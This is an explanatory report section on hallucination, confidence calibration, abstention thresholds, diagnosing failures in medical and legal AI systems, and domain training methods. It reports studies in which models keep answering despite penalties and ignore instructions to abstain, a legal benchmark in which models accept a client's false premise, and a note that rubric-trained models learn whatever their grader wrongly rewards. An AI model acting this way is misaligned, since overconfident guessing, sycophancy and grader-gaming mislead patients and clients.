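*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models responded even less to penalties for errors. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were told they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but the models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% and kept answering. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

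The two studies used different models and questions, and the *Nature* study offered credit for abstaining instead of subtracting points for errors. A small check in that study that did subtract points gave similar results, so this difference in wording is probably not the whole explanation. A team that writes "say so if you are unsure" into its hidden instructions should test whether the system follows them.

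### Assumptions and objections

The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors, that users' questions resemble those in the text, and that each fact is random and unrelated to the others. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the text, or questions unlike those in it, would only increase the model's errors. But real facts are often related, so a model that has never read about one drug's side effects may still infer them correctly from similar drugs. The 20% figure therefore applies better to birthdays and docket numbers than to pharmacology.

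The bound also covers only well-calibrated base models. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that writes statements that were not in its training data will very probably write some false ones, even if it is not well calibrated and however much data it was trained on. Their proof assumes that the training data do not indicate which unseen statements are true, so it has the same limits in fields where facts follow patterns.

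Simulations by Miao and Kearns, cited in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), support the theory. Models hallucinated more when more of the training facts were new. Hospitals that train models on patient records can use differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one record. But this method also disturbs calibration, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that this increased hallucinations.

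Some researchers think that hallucination is inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that for any list of models a computer can generate, there is a set of correct answers for which every model on the list gives at least one wrong answer. They define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. This proves that no model can be right about every conceivable subject, but not that a model must be wrong about a particular subject, such as drug doses.

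Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues count a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, so the two groups disagree partly about whether abstaining is a failure. A clinic that can pass a question to a nurse has little reason to count abstaining as a failure.

The weakest part of the theory is the claim that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises scores, but they do not show that developers would build more cautious models if the scoring changed. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point to another cause in post-training, where human raters prefer answers that agree with them. In Tangermann's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Wei Xing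 of the University of Sheffield argues that AI companies have no economic incentive to solve the problem. Hospitals and law firms may have a stronger incentive, since they suffer more of the consequences of an error.

### Measuring confidence against results

A team can measure calibration with the test cases it already has. Suppose a chatbot for tenants answers 200 questions and gives a confidence for each answer. The team groups the answers by confidence and counts how many in each group are right.

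| Stated confidence | Average | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–89% | 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\frac{40 \times 5 + 60 \times 10 + 100 \times 15}{200} = 11.5 \text{ points}.$$

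The average does not show that the largest gap is in the top group, where readers are most likely to trust the answer. It also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* describes a model whose calibration error rose during training because it became underconfident: its performance score climbed from 0.819 to 0.986 while its average confidence stayed at 0.84. A team should therefore report the whole table and the number of answers in each group. With 100 answers in the top group, the 80% figure has a margin of about 8 points either way.

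Calibration error also doesn't penalize a model for giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but the Brier score does. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the tenants' chatbot would score 0.20 if it always stated its overall accuracy, 72%.

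The most practical measure is accuracy against the share of questions answered. If the chatbot answers all 200 questions, it gets 72% right. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 70%, it answers 160 questions and gets 76% of them right. At 90% confidence or more, it answers 100 and gets 80% right. None of these thresholds would be enough for a service that needs 95% accuracy. It would need a better model or a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

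### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | The stated figure rises and falls with accuracy | One more line in the prompt |
| Sample several answers and compare their meanings | Wrong answers vary from run to run | Several times as much computing per question |
| Apply a conformal method | New questions come from the same population as the test questions | Typically hundreds of questions with known answers, and new ones when the users change |
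| Train the model to report calibrated confidence | The training questions have answers that a program can check | Access to the weights and a training run |

Asking models how confident they are has given mixed results in medicine. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* asked models for their confidence on 2,487 questions from a US medical exam benchmark. All the models tended to be overconfident. Calibration error was below 10% for GPT-4o but above 40% for Phi-3-Mini, a much smaller model. For every model, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer letter was a better guide to whether the answer was correct than its stated confidence. But these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, and a free-text answer has no single letter whose probability can be used.

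Results were much worse on answers written for patients. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found almost no relation between stated confidence and accuracy, with a correlation of at most 0.124. The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their worst errors. The share was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok. These are older models, so a clinic should repeat the measurement on the models it uses.

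A team can correct a model's stated confidence without changing the model. When the tenants' chatbot gives a confidence of 90–100%, it is right 80% of the time, so the software can display 80% instead. The displayed confidence then matches the average accuracy of those answers, but it cannot separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

**Comparing several answers.** If a tenant asks about a deadline, the model may reply "ten days", "you have 10 days" or "no later than the tenth day". The wording differs but the advice is the same. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, ignores such differences. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains, the software samples several answers, uses a language tool to group those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

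$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If all ten answers say ten days, $H$ is 0. If seven say ten days, two say fourteen and one says thirty, $H$ is 0.80. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. The system abstains when $H$ is above a limit that the team has chosen from test cases.

The method needs no retraining, and it detected errors better than word-level probabilities in Farquhar and colleagues' tests. It also works on commercial models whose internal probabilities are unavailable, which is why *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* applies it to answers about medical images.

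But it detects only inconsistency, so it misses mistakes that a model makes every time, as Müller and colleagues note. In Ding's results, GPT-4.1 was wrong on nearly half of the science questions it answered most consistently. Asking several models does not fully solve this problem, because medical models can also agree on a wrong answer (*Unanimously Wrong*, 2026).

**Conformal methods.** *Unanimously Wrong* also objects that many medical systems abstain based on a score threshold that guarantees nothing about errors. Conformal methods provide a guarantee. Suppose a team has 500 multiple-choice questions with known answers. It records the probability the model gives to the right option in each, and finds the level that this probability reaches in 451 of the 500. For a new question, the system lists every option at or above that level. If the new questions come from the same population, the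 list will contain the right option at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, though a poorer model will produce longer lists.

The system can then answer when the list has one option and refer the question when it has more. Even with the 90% guarantee, fewer than 90% of those single answers may be right. Suppose 60 of 100 new questions produce a single option, and the lists miss the right answer for 10 of the 100. If all 10 misses are among the 60, only 50 of the 60 single answers, or 83%, are right. Other conformal methods limit the rate of wrong answers directly, and a team that wants to control errors should use one of those.

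The promise is also an average over all users, so it can fail for children or for people with rare diseases. It no longer holds when the clinic starts to serve a different population.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested conformal prediction on medical multiple-choice questions and found it generally reliable for spotting overconfident answers, though the calibration of some commercial models needs further study. Using a larger model or training it to follow instructions did not consistently improve abstention. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made a model less certain without making it abstain more safely.

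**Training for calibrated confidence.** Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as benchmarks do. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward. A right answer at 90% confidence earns $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$. A wrong answer earns $-0.81$ at 90% confidence but only $-0.01$ at 10%.

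One might worry that the model would learn to give answers that are certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0. It gains nothing by doing so. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right].$$

This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

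The experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

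On new tasks, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than in the base model, while the other reward roughly halved the calibration error. Because only the reward differed, this is better evidence than the benchmark survey that grading causes overconfidence. But an error of 0.21 is still large, and none of the tests was medical or legal. A team that trains such a model on general questions will probably need to recalibrate it on the team's own cases.

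He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt, using the $t/(1-t)$ penalty. They found that an earlier attempt had failed because the usual training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, so the model never learns the difference. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties would not destabilise training.

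As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-weight model abstained on 49% of questions, up from 19%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still short of the 90% target, so a clinic that asked for 90% would get about one wrong answer in five, on average across those benchmarks.

### Setting the threshold from costs

The threshold should depend on what an error costs compared with passing the question to a person. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's answer is right, $C_E$ the cost of an error and $C_R$ the cost of a referral. Answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_E$, so the system should refer when

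$$(1-p)\,C_E > C_R, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_E}.$$

Suppose a call from a nurse costs a clinic £15 and a wrong answer costs £750 on average, including harm to the patient. The error is 50 times as costly, so the chatbot should answer only when $p$ is above 0.98. If a wrong hint from a mathematics tutor is only four times as bad as taking up a teacher's attention, the threshold is 0.75. The exam penalty follows the same rule. At a threshold of 0.98, an error loses 49 points, which puts the model 50 points below a right answer, compared with 1 point below if it abstains.

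The formula assumes that the person who takes over is always right. If the nurse would be wrong 3% of the time, referral costs £15 plus 3% of £750, and the threshold falls to 0.95. The cost of referral should also include any harm from delay, since a tenant whose deadline is tomorrow gains little from an appointment next week.

A team that cannot quantify the harm of errors can still choose a threshold from test results. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a standard procedure. The researchers try every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 on a separate set of questions, and add up the right answers the system would withhold and the wrong answers it would give. They keep the threshold with the lowest total. A clinic should count a wrong answer more heavily than a withheld right one, and should check the chosen threshold on fresh cases.

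Poor calibration can make the cost rule worse than having no system at all. Suppose the clinic's chatbot reports 99% confidence on each of 1,000 messages but is right on only 90% of them. At 99% accuracy it would make 10 errors, which cost as much as 500 referrals. That is less than the cost of referring all 1,000 messages to a nurse, so the chatbot answers them all. It actually makes 100 errors, which cost as much as 5,000 referrals, or five times as much as sending every message to a nurse.

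Wang and colleagues measured a version of this effect. Because the models did not adjust for the penalties, the researchers had a separate program apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below 0, the score for answering no questions, because they were too confident on questions they got wrong.

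High thresholds are also hard to verify. To be 95% sure that answers above the threshold are right at least 98% of the time, a team needs 149 separate test cases above it with no errors. If it finds any errors, it needs more cases. Most teams won't have that many expert-marked cases for each kind of emergency, so they should send emergency messages to a person however confident the model is.

Even a well-calibrated system can miss omissions. In the earlier example of the patient with a sudden, severe headache, a chatbot that explains how to take paracetamol safely may be 99% confident that everything it wrote is true. It may be right, but it did not mention a scan. If ten sampled answers all leave the scan out, their semantic entropy is zero. In NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a confidence threshold that covers only the claims in an answer would miss most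 of the serious risk.

The team can reduce this problem by defining $p$ as the probability that the answer includes every action the experts rated as necessary, rather than the probability that its statements are true. The team then has to calibrate $p$ on cases marked for omissions, as NOHARM's are. This probability is harder for the model to estimate because it depends on what the answer leaves out.

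Models can also be confidently wrong when a question leaves out important facts. In the medical tests in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removing key details changed the models' uncertainty much less than offering an option to abstain did. A model may therefore sound almost as sure when it has half of a patient's history as when it has all of it. For dangerous symptoms, a fixed list of questions is safer than a confidence threshold. For example, a chatbot would ask every patient with a headache how quickly the pain peaked, and refer anyone who says "within seconds" or does not answer.

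## Choosing the layer at which to fix a failure

Abstention keeps some wrong answers from users but does not fix the system that produced them. A team whose legal assistant fails its test could change the model, its training, the documents it searches or the screen the client sees, and could easily spend months on the wrong one.

The framework by Verma and colleagues at Georgia Tech sorts these options into four layers. The table lists the layers from the bottom up, each with an invented question about a tenants' chatbot.

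| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI models | General abilities with text, images and sound | Can the model read a photographed eviction notice? |
| Properties every sector needs | Robustness, privacy, interpretability, efficiency | Does the advice survive a spelling mistake? |
| Vertical adaptation | The sector's data, modelling, evaluation and interfacing | Does the chatbot use the local notice period? |
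| General problems between system and user | Trust, feedback, interface design | Can the tenant tell when to doubt an answer? |

Interpretability means people can understand why a model gave an output. Modelling here means giving the model abilities the sector's work requires, and interfacing means fitting the system to how people in that sector work.

The layers are mainly meant to stop teams from solving the same problem separately. For example, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training in any sector, so Verma and colleagues favour one shared measure of the damage over a new one for each sector.

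### The radiology and tutoring cases

The healthcare case is an assistant that helps radiologists interpret scans and write reports. Its data should include diagnostic conversations, which doctors must help select. Modelling should enable the assistant to take a patient's history and compare scans over time, since a shadow on a lung matters more if it has grown. Evaluation needs measures specific to this task because general text-quality scores miss clinically important differences, such as a negation.

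On interfacing, Verma and colleagues cite research in which reports contained fewer errors when experts and AI corrected them together. The benefit shrinks if the radiologist trusts the AI too much or dismisses it too readily. Lawyers and teachers can make the same mistakes, so the framework puts the general problem of trust in the top layer.

In education, the example is a tutor, whose data should cover many teaching strategies, subjects and kinds of learner. Verma and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning can model good teaching efficiently, because people define good teaching differently. They suggest letting learners specify how they want to be taught. But a pupil could then ask for full answers, which risks recreating the unrestricted tutor that Bastani and colleagues tested. Evaluation should cover motivation and engagement as well as right answers. In its interface, the tutor should refer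 to what the pupil can see, such as the diagram on the page.

### How problems move between layers

Verma and colleagues argue that the right layer at which to fix a problem can change. Their main example is search, where a system turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings have similar lists. Comparing long lists is slow when a system holds hundreds of millions of patient records or legal documents. In 2022, Kusupati and colleagues trained embeddings whose first part can be used alone as a shorter embedding. Embeddings one-fourteenth of the usual length matched full-size ones at classification and retrieval. OpenAI later used the method in its general embedding models, so a hospital no longer has to develop it.

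This is good evidence that a general solution can become part of general models, but weaker evidence that sector work led to the solution, because Verma and colleagues assert that link without documenting it.

Teams in several sectors reportedly found that models trained mainly on English did badly in South Asian languages. Developers responded by training new base models, which a single clinic could not have afforded to do. Efforts to address hallucination moved up to the user interface instead. Early research looked for ways to make doctors think before accepting an AI's advice, and designers in many fields now use general aids such as expressions of doubt and links to sources.

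### Diagnosing a failing system

The framework has no procedure for diagnosing a fault, but its layers suggest one. Suppose a tenant asks an AI legal assistant, "I missed the deadline to answer my landlord's claim, so how long do I have to pack?" Weekends don't count towards the deadline where she lives, so she still has two days to answer. The assistant accepts her mistaken belief that the deadline has passed and helps her plan the move.

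*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for faults of this kind. Legal experts used 461 Chinese and American court decisions to create simulated clients, who told their own side of the story. Each model could exchange up to ten messages with a client before writing a legal memo. In one failure, the model accepted the client's theory, asked questions that invited the client to confirm it, and put the unsupported conclusion in its memo. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

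To find the right layer, the team collects messages on which its assistant fails, then changes one thing at a time and repeats each run to allow for chance.

The team can start by checking whether the fault also occurs in other sectors, which published tests may already show. In medicine, *Cancer-Myth* (2025) found that no leading model of the time corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in questions from cancer patients. The model-ranking site Arena asked models 100 nonsensical questions from law, medicine, finance, software and physics. The share clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%, depending on the model. The fault is therefore general, and the team can try a general remedy, such as an instruction to check the user's assumptions. It still has to test the remedy, because in *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes made models accept more false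 premises.

Next, the team pastes the rule about weekends into the prompt. If the assistant now corrects the tenant, it lacked the rule, and the remedy is a better document collection or search. If it still accepts her mistake, better search alone won't help. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) classifies a wrong answer as a reasoning error if the search had found a relevant passage, and *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) found that models made many errors even when given the right case report. The assistant may also lack a fact about the client that no document collection contains, so the team should separately try adding the date the tenant received the claim.

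The team then tries a stronger model and keeps everything else the same. A generally stronger model may not be better at this task. Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of the 51 false premises in *IslamicLegalBench* but clearly rejected only 20% of Arena's nonsense questions. Arena also found that more reasoning often made models worse at spotting nonsense, perhaps because they are trained to solve whatever problem they receive. Anthropic's models did best on Arena's test, although the top-ranked model was also one of the three AI judges. The team should therefore try models from several providers on its own cases.

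Finally, a lawyer rewrites the messages to test whether the fault appears only when a layperson asks. The tenant's message might become "The tenant received the claim on 3 March. When does her time to respond expire?" This version adds a date and removes the false belief, and the team should test the two changes separately. If adding the date corrects the answer, the assistant should ask for it before answering. For broader tests, *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) has questions on Canadian case law that simulate users with different levels of legal knowledge.

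Current systems are weak at asking for facts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 picked up 84% of the relevant facts but asked only 58% of the questions that experts thought necessary. Models did worse with clients who deferred to the lawyer or said little.

| Result | Likely layer | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The fault recurs across sectors | Properties every sector needs | A general instruction or check, or a model trained to question premises |
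| It disappears with the right document | Vertical adaptation: data | A better document collection or search |
| It disappears with a stronger model | Large AI models | Switching models, if cost and privacy rules allow |
| It appears only when a layperson asks | Interfacing, or general problems between system and user | Questions that collect missing facts before the answer |
| It survives every change | Vertical adaptation: modelling | Training on the sector's examples, or referring such questions to a person |

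One fault can match several rows, so the team should test remedies together as well as separately. Suppose the assistant fails on 60 messages. Supplying the rule fixes 25 of them, a stronger model fixes 30, and both together fix 35. If the team switches models, building a search system to supply the rule would fix only five more.

As in a perturbation test, some cases need a different right answer, such as messages from tenants who really have missed the deadline.

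### AutoAdapt

A team adapting a model to its sector still has to choose between retrieval and several kinds of training. *AutoAdapt* (Sinha, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that automates this choice. The user supplies a task description, a dataset and limits such as cost or hardware, and the system produces an adapted model.

The system follows a decision chart that the researchers made by hand. It first chooses between retrieval, fine-tuning on example answers, and training on people's preferences between answers. At each step, several AI agents propose an option, using web searches and a database built from about 100,000 descriptions of published models and datasets. Other agents check the proposals against the user's data and limits, and another combines the results into a decision.

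AutoAdapt then tunes the training settings, such as how much each step changes the model's weights. Trying every combination would be impractical, so it tests a few on about a tenth of the data. A language model predicts how changing each setting would affect the score. AutoAdapt fits a statistical model to the measured and predicted scores and uses it to help choose the next trial. On medical exam questions, five to ten trials were enough.

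The researchers compared AutoAdapt with three earlier automated systems on ten tasks. Each system chose its own model and method, and the researchers repaired the earlier systems' code when it did not run. The table shows accuracy on four of the tasks.

| Task | AutoAdapt | AutoML-Agent | MLCopilot | DS-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 63.6% | 47.0% | 38.1% | 74.6% |
| Legal reasoning | 92.5% | 85.9% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
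| School science | 90.9% | 76.7% | 28.8% | 14.9% |
| Sorting shop products | 94.2% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 0.0% |

AutoAdapt did best on eight of the ten tasks, and Sinha and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 25%. But some rivals failed almost completely on some tasks, which makes AutoAdapt look better by comparison. In a second test, where every system fine-tuned the same base model, AutoAdapt scored 61.3% on the medical questions and 89.2% on the legal ones, compared with 58.1% and 86.2% for default settings. This is a modest gain for little extra time and money. The paper puts the average overhead at about 15 minutes and $4, while Microsoft's *AutoAdapt* announcement gives 30 minutes and $4.

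AutoAdapt's choice of method is less convincing than its tuning. In the paper's medical example, its agents picked fine-tuning because it was the most common method in the material they had found and because retrieval would need extra infrastructure. They did not test whether retrieval worked better on the task. The references they listed for the decision included collections of mathematics problems. A team should therefore diagnose the fault first and tell AutoAdapt which methods to consider.

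AutoAdapt also did not reach the 90% accuracy requested in the prompt on the medical questions. It used only models with fewer than 15 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Gemini scored 97.4% on US medical licensing questions without such adaptation, according to EMARKETER. The two sets of questions may differ, but the gap is so large that a hospital should try a leading general model before adapting a small one. AutoAdapt is more useful to a hospital that has to keep patient data on its own computers. That hospital would still need to run its own tests for brittleness and overconfidence, because AutoAdapt was scored only on how good the answers were.

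### Evidence for the framework

AutoAdapt has at least been tested against competitors, whereas the evidence for the four-layer framework is expert opinion. Verma and colleagues developed the framework in discussions among people who had built AI systems for well-being, web safety and business software, then adjusted it while working through case studies. These people will probably recognise common problems, but they may also share blind spots. The case studies show that the framework can describe a project, but not that it helps a team finish sooner or make fewer mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving the same failing systems to teams with and without the framework and comparing their repairs. The detailed cases cover only healthcare and education, so applying the framework to law relies on analogy.

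The boundaries between layers are blurred too. Robustness counts as a general property, but Verma and colleagues accept that it may need sector-specific work. Interfacing problems can belong to either of the top two layers. Two teams might therefore classify the tenant's false premise differently, which matters little if both run the same tests and find the same remedy.

A more serious limitation, which Verma and colleagues acknowledge, is that the framework leaves out institutions and policy. Suppose a law firm earns so little from each appeal that its lawyers have no time to check citations. A better model would make fewer errors, but the firm would still file the rest. The remedy might be a rule that a second lawyer checks every filing, which doesn't fit any of the framework's layers.

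### Whether general progress will make sector work unnecessary

Some people expect stronger general models to make most sector-specific work unnecessary. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he was not surprised that general models beat clinical tools in the *Nature Medicine* study. He added that this pattern is a big reason why Emergent Ventures, the grant programme he runs, quickly rejects a fairly large number of proposals. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told JMIR that general models large enough to take in specialist data often outperform smaller specialised ones.

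The evidence is disputed. OpenEvidence called for the *Nature Medicine* study's retraction, and one reviewer wrote in the *Peer Review File* that an earlier draft had "fundamental flaws". In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians rated OpenEvidence above three newer general models.

Verma and colleagues argue that sector work does more than "piggyback" on general models, because specialists find the faults, collect the data and design the tests that developers later use to improve those models. This explains why sector work has been useful, but it does not show that a hospital will still need an adapted system once the general models have improved. They concede that modelling for each sector may matter less as models become easier to adapt, such as by learning from a few examples in the prompt.

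Cowen's argument is strongest for modelling. It is weaker for data, because a model cannot learn a hospital's unpublished protocol or the date a tenant received a claim from general training. It is also weaker for evaluation, because a hospital needs its own test to find out whether a general model is good enough. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this division. General models took the top places and a model specialised in law came last, though it had only 8 billion weights. But even the best general model asked little more than half of the questions the experts wanted.

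A team can prepare for better models by keeping its test cases, documents and interface separate from the model. Each time a better one comes out, the team can repeat the diagnosis and remove any addition that no longer improves the answers.

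## Training a model on a sector's material

Training changes the weights of one model, so it doesn't carry over easily when a team switches to a better one. The table lists the options roughly in order of cost, and a team should try the cheaper ones first.

| Method | What it needs | What it can change | What it tends not to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | A few pages of text | Format, tone and which of its abilities the model uses | Missing skills |
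| Fine-tuning | Hundreds to tens of thousands of good answers | Format, habits and skill at a narrow task | Gaps in knowledge |
| Continued pretraining | Up to billions of words of sector text | Vocabulary and knowledge | Facts that change after training |
| Reward from expert rubrics | Realistic tasks with marking schemes, and a reliable grader | Thoroughness, citation and other working habits | Faults the rubric does not mention |

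### Instructions and examples in the prompt

A tutoring company might tell a model never to give the final answer before the pupil has tried, and add two sample conversations. This takes an afternoon, and the company can reuse the text with the next model.

Small changes to a model's prompt can have large effects. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that prompt changes sometimes altered a medical model's test scores significantly. A team should therefore improve the general model's prompt before comparing that model with a trained one. Otherwise, it may credit the training with a gain that a better prompt would have given.

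Google's report on its teaching model, *LearnLM* (2024), argues that prompting will probably remain the best way for education companies to control a tutor. Fine-tuning a model for each product costs money and needs maintenance, and better base models soon outperform the fine-tuned one. But teachers and developers also wanted the tutor to keep following its instructions when a pupil tries to get round them. Google trained the model to do this because a prompt cannot guarantee it.

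### Fine-tuning all or a few of the weights

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but for a large model this takes a lot of computing. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each table of weights $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With $B$ 16 columns wide and $A$ 16 rows high, the correction has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Biderman and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that training only the correction usually taught a model less about a new subject than full fine-tuning did, but preserved more of its other abilities.

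In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2025), Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues used LoRA to train a small Llama model on hospital discharge summaries, using 26,104 of them for training and testing. They also added a separate program to check each statement against the patient's record, since a model that has learned to write like a hospital doctor can still write down the wrong dose.

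Fine-tuning helps most when the task is new to the model. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning Google's first MedGemma model on several tasks. On a set of bowel tissue images that the model had not trained on, its classification score rose from 32.8 to 94.5. On chest X-ray reports, which it had already trained on, its score rose only from 29.5 to 30.3.

Training on a sector's material is much less reliable for adding facts. *FineTuneBench* (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services to teach models new information, then asked about it in different ways. The models answered 37% of these questions correctly on average, and only 19% when the new fact replaced an old one, as happens when a medical guideline changes.

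### Continued pretraining on sector text

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on next-word prediction, using raw text from the sector, such as court judgments or medical articles. *LegalOne* (2026), which presents a family of legal models, calls this stage mid-training. Nobody has to write example answers, but the developer needs a great deal of text and computing power.

The gains can be modest. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) trained a small text classifier on a further 13 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of court opinions. The classifier's two scores for sorting US Supreme Court opinions by subject rose from 65.3 to 67.5 and from 75.7 to 77.5. A version trained from scratch scored below the general model on both.

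Including general text in the training data helps even when the goal is a legal model. In *LegalMidm*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) built a Korean legal model with continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning. At both stages, a mixture of legal and general text gave better legal results on average than legal text alone. For fine-tuning, they used seven parts general data to three parts legal.

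They also tested how to include the law in the training examples. Training the model to write out the relevant statute after its answer gave 56% accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Putting the statute in the question gave 65%, about the same as leaving it out (64%). Answers to open questions also improved most when the question included the statute. So a team that plans to supply documents with each question should probably train the model that way too.

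### Rewards from expert rubrics

Developers can train a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers. This works less well in law, where a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) compared rewarding a model for its final decision with rewarding it for covering the legal issues that lead to that decision. Rewarding coverage of the issues gave better results, but training took 41.6 hours instead of 18.6.

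Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, used a similar method for Tenet, the model it announced in 2026. The training set had about 1,750 tasks, each with a short request from a partner, a file of documents and a rubric of about 50 pass-or-fail criteria. The model made eight attempts at each task, and an AI grader marked them. The reward combined the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect score. Training made the model more likely to work as it had in its better attempts. The training took two months on about 150 high-end chips, even though Harvey used LoRA.

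On Harvey's own test, Tenet met every criterion on almost twice as many unseen tasks as its base model, Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. These figures imply that Tenet still missed at least one criterion in about four out of five tasks. A small improvement on each criterion can also nearly double the number of perfect answers. If each task's 50 criteria were independent, raising the rate at which a model meets each one from 95.5% to 96.7% would raise the share of tasks it completes perfectly from 10% to 19%.

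The gain was smaller on some other tests. It was 2 points on contract tasks. On the hard questions in PRBench, an outside test of professional reasoning, the score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which was not statistically significant. Tenet seems to have learned to work through a file more thoroughly, which is useful but different from knowing more law.

A model trained this way also learns whatever its grader mistakenly rewards. A team should therefore keep some rubrics out of training and have a different grader, or its own experts, mark the final test.

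### How MedGemma, LearnLM and Thomson were built

MedGemma is based on Gemma 3, a general model whose weights Google publishes. For the smaller version, which has 4 billion weights, Google first trained the image-processing part on more than 33 million medical images with text. It then continued pretraining on a mixture that was 10% medical images. Google also trained both this version and a text-only version with 27 billion weights to imitate a larger model's answers to medical questions, including about 200,000 synthetic questions. The last step was reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

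A radiologist compared the smaller model's chest X-ray reports with the originals and judged that 81% would lead to the same or a better clinical decision. But only one radiologist judged the reports, and they knew which ones came from the model. Google also says that MedGemma 1.5, the 2026 version, should not go into use without further clinical fine-tuning.

For LearnLM, Google mixed teaching conversations into the post-training of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each conversation began with specific instructions on how to teach, so the model learned to follow a teacher's chosen method instead of one fixed style. Training on people's preferences between replies worked much better than imitation alone. Education experts then played pupils in 49 scenarios, and other experts who compared the conversations preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro by an average of 13% on a scale of preference strength. A later classroom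 trial is better evidence of whether pupils learn, because this comparison measured only experts' preferences. Google has since included some of the improvements in its general model, Gemini 2.0.

Thomson is a legal, tax and news model from the information company Thomson Reuters. Chen, Parker and colleagues (*Thomson*, 2026) started from Qwen3.5, an open model already trained to follow instructions. They retrained its values and continued pretraining, then trained it on preferences and with rewards, including one for accurate citation. According to *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, the pretraining text totaled 200 billion tokens, split roughly equally among the company's documents, synthetic professional tasks and general material.

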